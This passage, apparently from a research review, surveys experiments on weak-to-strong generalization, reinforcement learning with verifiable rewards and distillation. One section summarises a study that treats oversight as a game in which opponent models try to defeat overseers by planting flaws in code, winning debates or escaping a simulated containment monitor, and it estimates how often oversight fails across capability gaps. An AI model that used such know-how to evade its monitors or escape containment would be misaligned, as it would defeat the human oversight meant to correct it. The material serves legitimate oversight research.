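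Most of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on plain training did not help consistently. The unsuccessful methods included having the student relabel its own training data and then teaching a fresh copy from the new labels, training only on questions the student was unsure about, and applying simple classifiers to the student's internal activity to find and remove suspicious labels. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.135 on one standard test and 0.079 on another).

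EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Alternatively, the gap may have been too small for the confidence loss to matter. EleutherAI roughly converts 16 times the parameters to about 256 times the computing power, and Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit at a gap of that size. Either way, methods that work on one task or gap can fail on another. EleutherAI points out that finding out whether a method works in a given case takes a set of answers more reliable than the supervisor's own.

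*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used open-ended requests instead of yes-or-no questions. The weak model writes whole answers, and the strong model learns to imitate them. The strong models had already been trained as assistants, so learning from a weaker model could make them worse. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a reference model, and the scores below are average win rates in percent.

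| What the strong model learned from | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| A 3B model's ordinary answers | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| A 3B model's answers, with a confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| A 3B model's answers after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive answers from the 3B model | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Training on a weaker model's ordinary answers made both strong models much worse than they were before, much as weak supervision had harmed some large models at chess. The contrastive method avoids this by comparing the weak model before and after preference training. It favours the words that this training made more likely, so the strong model learns more from what the weak model was taught to prefer and less from its general level of writing. However, the weak model's preference training used scores from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model,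 so the supervision did not all come from a 3-billion-parameter model, and the real gap was smaller than the sizes suggest.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that smaller gaps bring larger improvements, because a 7B student gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one. It also reports that larger students gain more, because a 7B student with a 3B supervisor improved more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor. These findings are compatible once supervisor size is considered. In the first comparison, the same student had a better supervisor, while in the second, both models were larger and the ratio between them barely changed, from 2 to 2.3. Better supervisors and larger students both helped, as they had on the language tasks in 2023, so the size gap may matter less than the quality of each model.

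### Oversight as a contest

In these experiments the strong model never tries to defeat its supervisor, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game in which it does. One model is the overseer, the other is an opponent instructed to get past it, and neither receives any training. The researchers use four steps to predict the result from the two models' general capability.

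1. Give each model one general rating. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings corresponds to a chance of winning.
2. Have every model play against every other in both roles. The win rates yield two further ratings for each model, one for its skill as an overseer in that game and one for its skill as an opponent.
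3. Fit a line that relates general rating to skill in each role.
4. Turn the difference in skill into a probability that the overseer wins.

The line in the third step has up to three parts. Below some general rating g₁, a model cannot really play, and its skill stays at a minimum E₁. Above a higher rating g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. In between, each point of general rating adds α points of skill:

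skill(g) = E₁ + α · (g − g₁), for g between g₁ and g₂

The last step uses the standard Elo formula:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's skill − overseer's skill) / 400))

If the opponent is 200 points more skilled, the exponent is 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16. The overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 24 percent.

The slope α determines how much a gap in general capability affects the overseer's chance of winning. Suppose an overseer and an opponent with equal general ratings are evenly matched in some game, and the opponent is then replaced by one whose general rating is 400 points higher. If greater general capability does not help opponents in this game, the overseer still wins half the time. If opponents gain half a point of skill per general point, the skill gap is 200 points and the overseer wins 24 percent of the time. If they gain a full point,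 the overseer wins 9 percent of the time.

The measured slopes differed widely. In a debate and in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its monitor, better models made better overseers but hardly better opponents. In a game about flaws planted in computer code, opponents improved faster than overseers. Better models won more often as opponents because they planted more flaws that worked, and these were no harder to spot than the working flaws planted by weaker models.

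Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden culprit through discussion | 13.5% |
| Finding planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulation | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The containment figure may reflect the game itself more than the gap in capability. If opponents' skill at the game hardly depends on their general rating, a more capable opponent should make little difference, and the overseer must have been losing to weaker opponents too.

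The estimates also allow for help from intermediate models, as in bootstrapping. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that skill in both roles rises one for one with general rating. The overseer then has a 50 percent chance of winning against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher. If it instead oversees a model 200 points above it, and that model oversees the final opponent, each step has a 76 percent chance of success and both steps together have a 58 percent chance. This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that a model is trustworthy once its overseer has won. The success rates in the table use whichever number of steps gives the highest rate.

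The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart, and the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The same researchers' post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls towards zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, more than three times the range they tested.

### Can one number describe a gap?

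The formula does not account for where a model's capability came from. It predicts the same skill for two opponents with the same general rating, even if one is a very large model and the other a small one with reasoning training. The method therefore assumes that the source of capability doesn't affect skill at a given general rating, which a matched comparison would test.

Benchmark results give this assumption some support. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on 17 benchmarks, so models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The next component, which is barely distinguishable from noise, separates models that are good at acting as agents from models that are good at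 vision and maths. The models at the agent end are mostly Anthropic's Claude models. The other end includes the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini, but also GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Reasoning training does not appear as a separate dimension. However, the analysis kept only each model's best score across reasoning settings, so it could have missed some effects of reasoning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale, though they acknowledge that no single number cleanly captures capability. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up pretraining, scores 2.09. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16 at its high setting. The best models have been improving by about 0.55 points a year, so the two are about a month and a half of progress apart. By this measure they would make a good pair for a matched comparison.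 But a model can do much better or worse on a particular test than its overall score predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did much better than predicted on a coding benchmark. Experimenters would therefore need to match the two models on the task being studied as well as on the general scale.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that Elo ratings measure the chance of beating someone else, which does not translate into an amount of ability. A 400-point gap therefore does not correspond to a fixed difference between what the stronger model and its supervisor can do. Chatbot Arena's ratings also depend on what voters like, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this is why some weaker models did not follow the expected pattern in a simple test game.

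The general rating combines the effects of size and training, as the list of models shows. Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B and is rated 55 points higher. Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size, is rated another 48 points higher. The change in training thus raised the rating almost as much as the increase in size, and the method treats the two changes alike.

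None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, although such models were available when Engels and colleagues ran the experiments in early 2025. Their results don't show whether reasoning models would fall on the fitted lines. If they did, the source of a gap would matter little in these games once the general ratings were known. If they were better opponents than their ratings predict, the method would make oversight look safer than it is. In the earlier example, the overseer's chance would fall from 24 to 15 percent if the opponent had 100 more points of skill than expected, and rise to 36 percent if it had 100 fewer. Reasoning models might also be better overseers than their ratings predict.

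A reasoning model could also fall off the line because its general rating is too low. The rating comes from people who vote on everyday conversations, and they may not notice much of what reasoning training adds. The model's skill in every game would then look surprisingly high. To rule this out, experimenters could add reasoning models to the games and repeat the analysis with a general score based on difficult problems.

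## What happens when the gap comes from reasoning training?

Most experiments on scale gaps used short answers, such as yes, no or a chess move. Reasoning models write long solutions, which gives a weak supervisor more ways to help. The supervisor can write solutions for the stronger model to imitate, supply the answer key for reinforcement learning, or comment on drafts. Researchers have tried all three since 2025, usually with small open models and competition mathematics. Hardly any of these experiments had a model without reasoning training supervise a model with it.

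### A small teacher that reasons

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) took their teachers from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They used five sizes, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, each in versions with and without RLVR on maths problems, and they call the RLVR-trained versions reasoners. The students had 7B, 14B or 32B parameters and no RLVR, though the 7B student had extra pretraining on mathematics. The experiment has three steps.

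1. The teacher writes one solution to each training problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students.
2. The student learns to reproduce these solutions, including those that end in a wrong answer. In a second version, Yuan and colleagues first discard every solution with a wrong final answer.
3. Another copy of the student goes through RLVR with the true answers. Its score is the ceiling.

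Yuan and colleagues' measure, reasoning gap recovered (RGR), is PGR with the teacher as the weak supervisor and this score as the ceiling.

The 7B student had these scores on 500 MATH test problems.

| How the 7B student learned | Score | Change from untrained | RGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.2% | – | – |
| All solutions from the 0.5B reasoner (own score 32.2%) | 52.0% | −8.2 | 41% |
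| Correct solutions from the 0.5B reasoner | 69.2% | +9.0 | 77% |
| All solutions from the 1.5B reasoner (own score 59.0%) | 71.2% | +11.0 | 58% |
| Correct solutions from the 1.5B reasoner | 79.0% | +18.8 | 94% |
| RLVR with true answers | 80.2% | +20.0 | Ceiling |

RGR can be positive even when supervision makes the student worse. Imitating everything the 0.5B teacher wrote lowered the student's score by 8.2 points, yet RGR is 41 percent, because the formula measures progress from the teacher's score rather than the student's starting score.

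With the 1.5B teacher, the teacher scores 21.2 points below the ceiling. The untrained student scores 1.2 points above the teacher and 20 below the ceiling. The 20 points are a reasoning gap in the strict sense, because they separate the same model before and after RLVR. The other 1.2 points understate the effect of size and maths pretraining, because the teacher had already gone through RLVR, which made up for most of what it lacked in both. The experiment therefore tests more than reasoning training. The teacher and the ceiling model both have reasoning training, so by the working definitions the whole 21.2 points between them are a scale gap.

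The supervisor therefore already has the reasoning training that the student lacks. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a small reasoner can turn a larger ordinary model into a reasoner. Their experiment didn't test whether an ordinary model can supervise a reasoner.

The comparison of teachers is nearly a matched one, but it matches supervisors rather than the models they supervise. The two teachers were about equally accurate on MATH. The 1.5B reasoner scored 59.0 percent because of its reasoning training, and the 32B model without RLVR scored 60.4 percent because of its size. The student that imitated the reasoner reached 71.2 percent, against 67.2 percent for the student that imitated the larger model.

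Enlarging the ordinary teacher from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference to the student. The 32B teacher solved 17 of the 40 contest problems in AMC, and its student solved 16, the same number as before training. The 1.5B reasoner solved only 11, but its student solved 21. These scores are noisy, and even on MATH a 4-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. But the pattern recurs across several tests and teacher sizes, which makes the result more convincing.

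In theory, a less accurate supervisor can be the better one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student learns. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The proofs cover only linear learners, which are much simpler than language models.

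### What do the teacher's solutions teach?

Filtering with the true answers raised the student's score from 71.2 to 79.0 percent, but a supervisor who cannot solve the problems has no answer key to filter with. An RGR of 58 percent is therefore a fairer estimate of what weak supervision achieved than 94 percent. It is still generous, because the teachers had also learned to reason from problems with known answers.

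Some of the gain probably has little to do with reasoning. GPQA is a test of hard science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25 percent. The untrained 7B student scored 14.1 percent, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training to imitate only the 1.5B teacher's incorrect maths solutions, it scored 35.9 percent. Those solutions showed it how to work towards an answer and state it, though they can hardly have taught it any biology.

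Answer length does not fully explain the results either. On AMC, the untrained student wrote about 880 tokens per answer, and the student with RLVR wrote about 1,120. The student that imitated the 1.5B teacher wrote about 1,550 but solved two fewer problems than the student with RLVR.

The best evidence for elicitation comes from the wrong solutions. On MATH, the 7B student reached 70.2 percent after imitating only solutions with wrong answers, about 10 points more than it had scored untrained. One problem that Yuan and colleagues reproduce shows how this could happen. It asks for the last digit of a count of nested sets, and the teacher correctly worked out that the count is

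2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + 4¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰

The teacher then wrongly wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0, so its final answer was 0 instead of 5. The untrained student had used a wrong method, but after learning from the teacher's solutions, it used the teacher's correct method and got the arithmetic right.

But a solution with one slip is still mostly good reasoning. A supervisor that did not know the method would write a different kind of wrong solution, and this experiment cannot show what a student would learn from it. The correct and wrong solutions also come from different problems, so the 8.8-point difference between the two students may partly be due to differences in problem difficulty.

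Strong models seem to need a weak teacher's working as well as its final answers. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), strong models that learned from a weak model's final answers alone ended up less accurate at maths than their teachers. This matters for oversight because many supervisors can only approve or reject an answer. A supervisor who can write out a sound approach to the problem is in a much better position.

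### Passing on what training changed

A student model that already reasons better than its teacher can get worse by imitating it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B reasoning model that scored 56.7 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its teacher was a 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5 to 51.3 percent. Training the student to match the teacher's choice of words lowered its score to about 50 percent.

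Feng and colleagues then passed on only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher. For each word fragment the student might write next, they calculated

reward = log(teacher's probability after training) − log(teacher's probability before training)

If training doubled the small model's probability of a fragment, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If training halved it, the reward is −0.69. The reward depends only on this change, so the small model's original preference for a fragment cancels out. A penalty keeps the student close to its original behaviour. With this method, the 7B student rose to 63.1 percent, and a 4B student rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. A teacher can therefore help improve a student that already performs better than it does.

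Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* to compare two sources for this direction. The reasoning gap was between a 4B model before and after RLVR. The scale gap was between a 0.6B model and a 4B model, neither with the extra RLVR. In both cases, they added the difference between the two small models to an 8B model's own predictions and trained the 8B model towards the result. The scores below are averages in percent.

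| Gap between the small models | Subject | Small models' scores | Student before and after | Student's gain per point of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Maths | 14.9 and 48.8 | 17.0 → 51.8 | 1.03 |
| Scale | Maths | 1.7 and 14.9 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning | Code | 54.8 and 61.5 | 57.6 → 60.9 | 0.49 |
| Scale | Code | 18.8 and 54.8 | 57.6 → 58.8 | 0.03 |

This is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of the scale gap and the reasoning gap. The last column roughly adjusts for their unequal sizes, and by that measure the reasoning gap produced the larger gain in both subjects. In code, its gain was larger even before this adjustment, although the scale gap was more than five times as wide.

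Several other differences could explain this. The 4B model with RLVR was better than the student at both subjects, so it was not a weak supervisor. An 8B model may also already have most of the abilities that a 4B model has and a 0.6B model lacks, in which case the scale gap would add little.

The student was also Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off, and it solved about 24 percent of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems that way. With the mode on, the same model solved 72 percent in tests reported in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). The signal from RLVR may partly have brought out an ability that the student's developers had already given it. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how easily that ability can be brought out than of how well weak models can supervise reasoners.

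Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* that a teacher's test score is also a poor guide to how much it will help. They try out each teacher's guidance on a student before any training, then train the student on the guided answers that pass a check. In their instruction-following experiment, later versions of the teacher scored higher but wrote shorter, degenerate answers, so the researchers chose an earlier version. They also found that the difference between two small models' predictions can be misleading. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, even though both probabilities are close to zero. Their method ignores the ratio in such cases.

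In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7B teacher and a 4B student take turns extending one reasoning trace. The student gives the final answer but does not learn from the teacher. On its own, the student solved 96.9 percent of a set of maths problems. It solved 93.0 percent with an untrained teacher and only 89.8 percent with a teacher that had ordinary reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues then rewarded a teacher for helping a partner reach the right answer. With this teacher, the student solved 96.1 percent of the maths problems, and its score on logic questions rose from 81.2 to 82.8 percent, a gain of two questions out of 128. Reasoning training had made the teacher better at solving problems itself but worse at helping the student, and training it to cooperate mostly reversed that harm.

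### Reinforcement learning with poor rewards

RLVR normally relies on a correct answer key. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the key is very short, partly wrong or missing. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on maths, science and puzzles about graphs. No second model acts as supervisor, so the experiments have no capability gap, but they show how a model learning to reason responds to the kind of errors a weak supervisor would make.

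The results depended on how quickly the training reward levelled off. Rahman and colleagues call a run saturated at the first step where the average reward reaches 99 percent of its highest value. Trained on only eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and gained 29.7 points on a separate maths test, while Llama-3.2-3B took 55 steps and gained 10.8. Llama saturated sooner because it was largely memorising the answers, whereas Qwen kept learning methods that worked on other problems.

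For the second test, Rahman and colleagues corrupted part of the answer key. Training still worked for most models when 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70 percent wrong, but the Llama models did worse once 50 percent were wrong, and so did the Qwen models on the graph puzzles. In maths, the Llama model received almost as much reward with a corrupted key as with a clean one, so it was learning the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

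This was a demanding test, because each wrong answer was the model's own most common mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains why that matters. In the usual form of RLVR, the model attempts a problem several times, and training compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

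Suppose the answer key is wrong and none of eight attempts matches it. Every attempt earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If two of the eight match the wrong answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Those two attempts get an advantage of about 1.7, the other six get about −0.6, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

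Random errors should therefore do less harm than plausible ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) created wrong answers by changing the correct ones by small random amounts. RLVR still worked well when 60 percent of the answers were wrong. At 90 percent, it did worse than training on a single problem with a correct answer, even though about 120 correct answers remained.

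Strong models may therefore learn to predict human mistakes here too, as Burns and colleagues warned. An error rate that seems tolerable in a test with random errors could do much more damage if the errors were human mistakes that the model can reproduce.

In the third test, the models had no answer key and generated their own rewards. Under majority voting, an attempt earns a reward if it agrees with the model's most common answer. This helped only the Qwen models with extra maths pretraining. A 3B Qwen model improved at science, then collapsed because it had learned to give the same answer every time. Rewarding models for confidence led to collapse in every setting. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models with weak reasoning can get worse when trained without labels. Starting with easier problems helped models of every size.

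### What prepares a model to learn from weak rewards?

In maths, Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama model, which failed to learn from weak rewards, gave more varied answers than the Qwen models, so trying too few approaches does not seem to explain its failure. But its reasoning was less faithful, meaning that the steps it wrote often did not support its answer, even when the answer was right. They conclude that the faithfulness of a model's reasoning before reinforcement learning predicts whether it can learn from weak rewards.

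The evidence for this is clearest in maths. In science, all the models had high faithfulness, and on the graph puzzles Llama and the maths-trained Qwen model were about equal. The variety of a model's faithful answers, however, matched the results in all three subjects. Another language model judged both faithfulness and variety, and Rahman and colleagues checked only a small sample of its judgements by hand.

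The researchers then tried to get better results from Llama-3.2-3B by preparing it differently. Some versions got extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. Separately, some versions learned from full reasoning traces for 43,500 problems, and others from only the final solutions to the same problems. All versions then went through reinforcement learning with weak rewards.

| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong answers | Majority voting |
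|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Final solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining and final solutions | No clear gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Extra pretraining and reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

The traces also delayed saturation and made the model's reasoning more faithful, as Rahman and colleagues had predicted. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because traces could also help in other ways, for example by teaching the model to check its work.

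The rescue depended on good supervision earlier, since all 43,500 traces ended in a verified correct answer. Yuan and colleagues' students likewise learned from teachers that had gained their skill by training with correct answers. In both experiments, weak supervision worked after someone had given the teacher or the student strong supervision, which nobody could provide for abilities that no person has.

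### Weak models as critics

Criticising a solution may be easier than producing one. Jin and colleagues had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic can help without knowing the solution, for example by noticing a missing condition or suggesting a case to check.

One test used reasoning models on 60 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B solved 43 alone on a single attempt and 45 with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 24 alone. Both models had reasoning training, so the gap between them was one of scale. Chance could easily produce a difference of two problems out of 60.

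The gains were larger on IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions. Phi-4, a 14B model without long reasoning, succeeded on 61.6 percent of the requests alone and on 72.1 percent after comments from a 3.8B model. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without comments, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the comments. They did rerun the test with the most harmful comments they could find, such as ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts per request, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 88.0 percent of requests with these comments, compared with 77.8 percent without revision. Much of the improvement may therefore come from taking a second look at the answer. On GPQA, however, harmful comments eliminated the benefit.

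Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to work without the critic. Using only the comments worth keeping, they trained the model to write what it would have written after reading a comment, but without seeing it. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6 percent to a best score of 68.7 percent. On GPQA science questions, it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3 percent by the tenth. The strong and weak models in the science experiment were both base models, so this was again a scale gap.

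Jin and colleagues decided which comments to keep by checking whether the revised answer was correct. They therefore needed an answer key, although the weak critic did not. Without one, they would have needed another way to remove misleading comments, and their results show that such comments can do harm.

### A weaker model writes the answer key

*SwS* (2025) comes closest to having an ordinary model supervise a reasoner. The experiment took a Qwen2.5 7B model that had already been through RLVR and gave it more RLVR on new problems of the kinds it found hard. With no stronger model to supply the answers, the experiment took them from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a maths model that was generally less accurate than the student but better in some areas. The two models are the same size, so the gap between them comes from training. Reasoning training isn't the only difference, because the teacher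 also had extra maths pretraining and instruction training of its own.

The student improved further when trained on the weaker teacher's answers. *SwS* attributes this to a filter that removes problems on which student and teacher consistently disagree. On the remaining problems, the student struggles but sometimes reaches the teacher's answer.

Unlike the filters that Yuan and Jin used, this one doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a real supervisor could apply it. It protects the student from many of the teacher's mistakes, but it also removes the teacher's correct answers to problems the student consistently gets wrong, which is where a strong model most needs a supervisor.

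## Why might the origin of a gap matter?

When a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels, it learns which task to do, and it may also learn the supervisor's mistakes. Both effects are reasons to expect scale gaps and reasoning gaps to behave differently. If labels can only bring out abilities the strong model already has, it matters whether RLVR creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. And if the strong model overtakes its supervisor only where it doesn't copy the supervisor's mistakes, it matters whether reasoning training makes the two models' mistakes more or less similar.

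### Counting what a model can do in many attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem about once in every twenty attempts. A test with a single attempt will usually count this as a failure, although the model has some ability to solve the problem. Pass@k gives credit for that ability. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem

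pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and after RLVR it always solves six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Training has made this model twelve times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve four problems that it could previously solve given many attempts.

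*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after RLVR on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models did much better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and maths questions, a 32B model scored about 9 points higher before RLVR than after it when given 128 attempts. The scores below are for a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 821 difficult maths problems that it had not been trained on.

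| RLVR training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model with hundreds of attempts might reach some answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind the correct answers to the hardest school-level problems, which the models got right less than 5 percent of the time. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with a sound solution in at least one attempt. The pattern was the same in code, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the untrained 7B model eventually solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

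Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning traces. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat the original model at every number of attempts, so it had gained something the original lacked.

The evidence that RLVR narrows a model's range is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. When Yue and colleagues ran six RLVR algorithms under the same conditions, pass@256 on the 821 problems was between 67.0 and 69.7 percent after training, against 69.1 percent before. On an easier test, all six scored slightly higher than the model had before training. The more robust result is that pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 hardly changed.

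### Does longer training add abilities?

One reply is that these training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of maths, code, science and puzzles. They report that it learned to solve some tasks that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it may have had more to build on than an ordinary pretrained model.

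Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer an explanation of how both results could be right. A model gives each possible next word fragment a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. For a simplified case with a single choice of fragment, they show that the expected change in the score of fragment v is

η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

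where η is the learning rate, π(v) is the fragment's current probability, A(v) is its advantage (how much better than average the attempts containing it did), and the sum covers all the other fragments u. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, a fragment with a probability of one in 10,000 changes a thousand times more slowly than an equally useful one with a probability of one in ten. Early training therefore strengthens choices that the model already makes often, and its range may shrink. Once those choices have a probability close to 1, the factor 1 − π(v) almost stops their growth. A better choice that was rare can then gain ground if the model happens to try it.

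By this account, a model's range should narrow and then widen, but the runs in which it narrowed may have ended too soon to show the widening. The theory doesn't predict how many steps the widening should take, so it is hard to refute with a run of any particular length.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) think the total hides gains and losses that partly cancel. They tracked problems that a 7B model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable early in RLVR, but more of the previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

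Chen and colleagues point out that RLVR usually makes only a few attempts at each problem, eight in this case. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of success is probably around one in eight, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem cannot widen the model's range, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests. The model would normally learn nothing from eight failures, so their version penalises each one, which pushes the model towards approaches it has not tried.

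The gains were small. With the final method, pass@256 matched the untrained model on one harder test and beat it by 0.2 points on another. It rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, which is only three more problems out of 30. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a problem was impossible for the model. A model with a one in 1,000 chance on each attempt would still fail all 256 about 77 percent of the time.

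A few good examples helped much more than a change in the formula. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. They then picked problems at the edge of what each model could solve, had a teacher write reasoning traces for about 20 of them, and trained the model on these before more RLVR. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the original models'. This fits Yue and colleagues' view of distillation, since the new methods came from the teacher. RLVR then made the model use them reliably.

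### Choosing methods and combining them

Experiments on artificial tasks can control what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) first trained models on step-by-step solutions that worked forwards from the given facts, backwards from the goal, or in a random mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then taught the models trained on both strategies to match the strategy to the problem. Models that had seen only one strategy never learned the other. They improved on longer problems, then levelled off at about 60 percent accuracy with forward reasoning and 50 percent with backward reasoning.

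Other work suggests that reinforcement learning can build new methods from familiar parts. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produce trees of new shapes, though they still struggled with certain lopsided trees. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on definitions. The models already knew how to add and multiply, but knowing these operations does not by itself make a model good at combining them to reach a target.

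*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues more strictly that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the original model already contains. Even a new combination could fit this description if the original model had a tiny chance of producing it. But a solution that appears once in a billion attempts has no practical use, and training that makes it common has done much of what people normally mean by teaching.

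### What changes inside the model?

Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning is better formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked features in a 1.5B model, which are recurring patterns in its internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as the start of a new step. Short reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around an answer. Adding these features by hand to the activity of the model from before reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

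Training for another 2,000 steps did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent when correct answers in any format were counted. Du and colleagues looked at 29 grade-school problems that a related maths model of the same size got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and on average it was right in 23.5 percent of single attempts.

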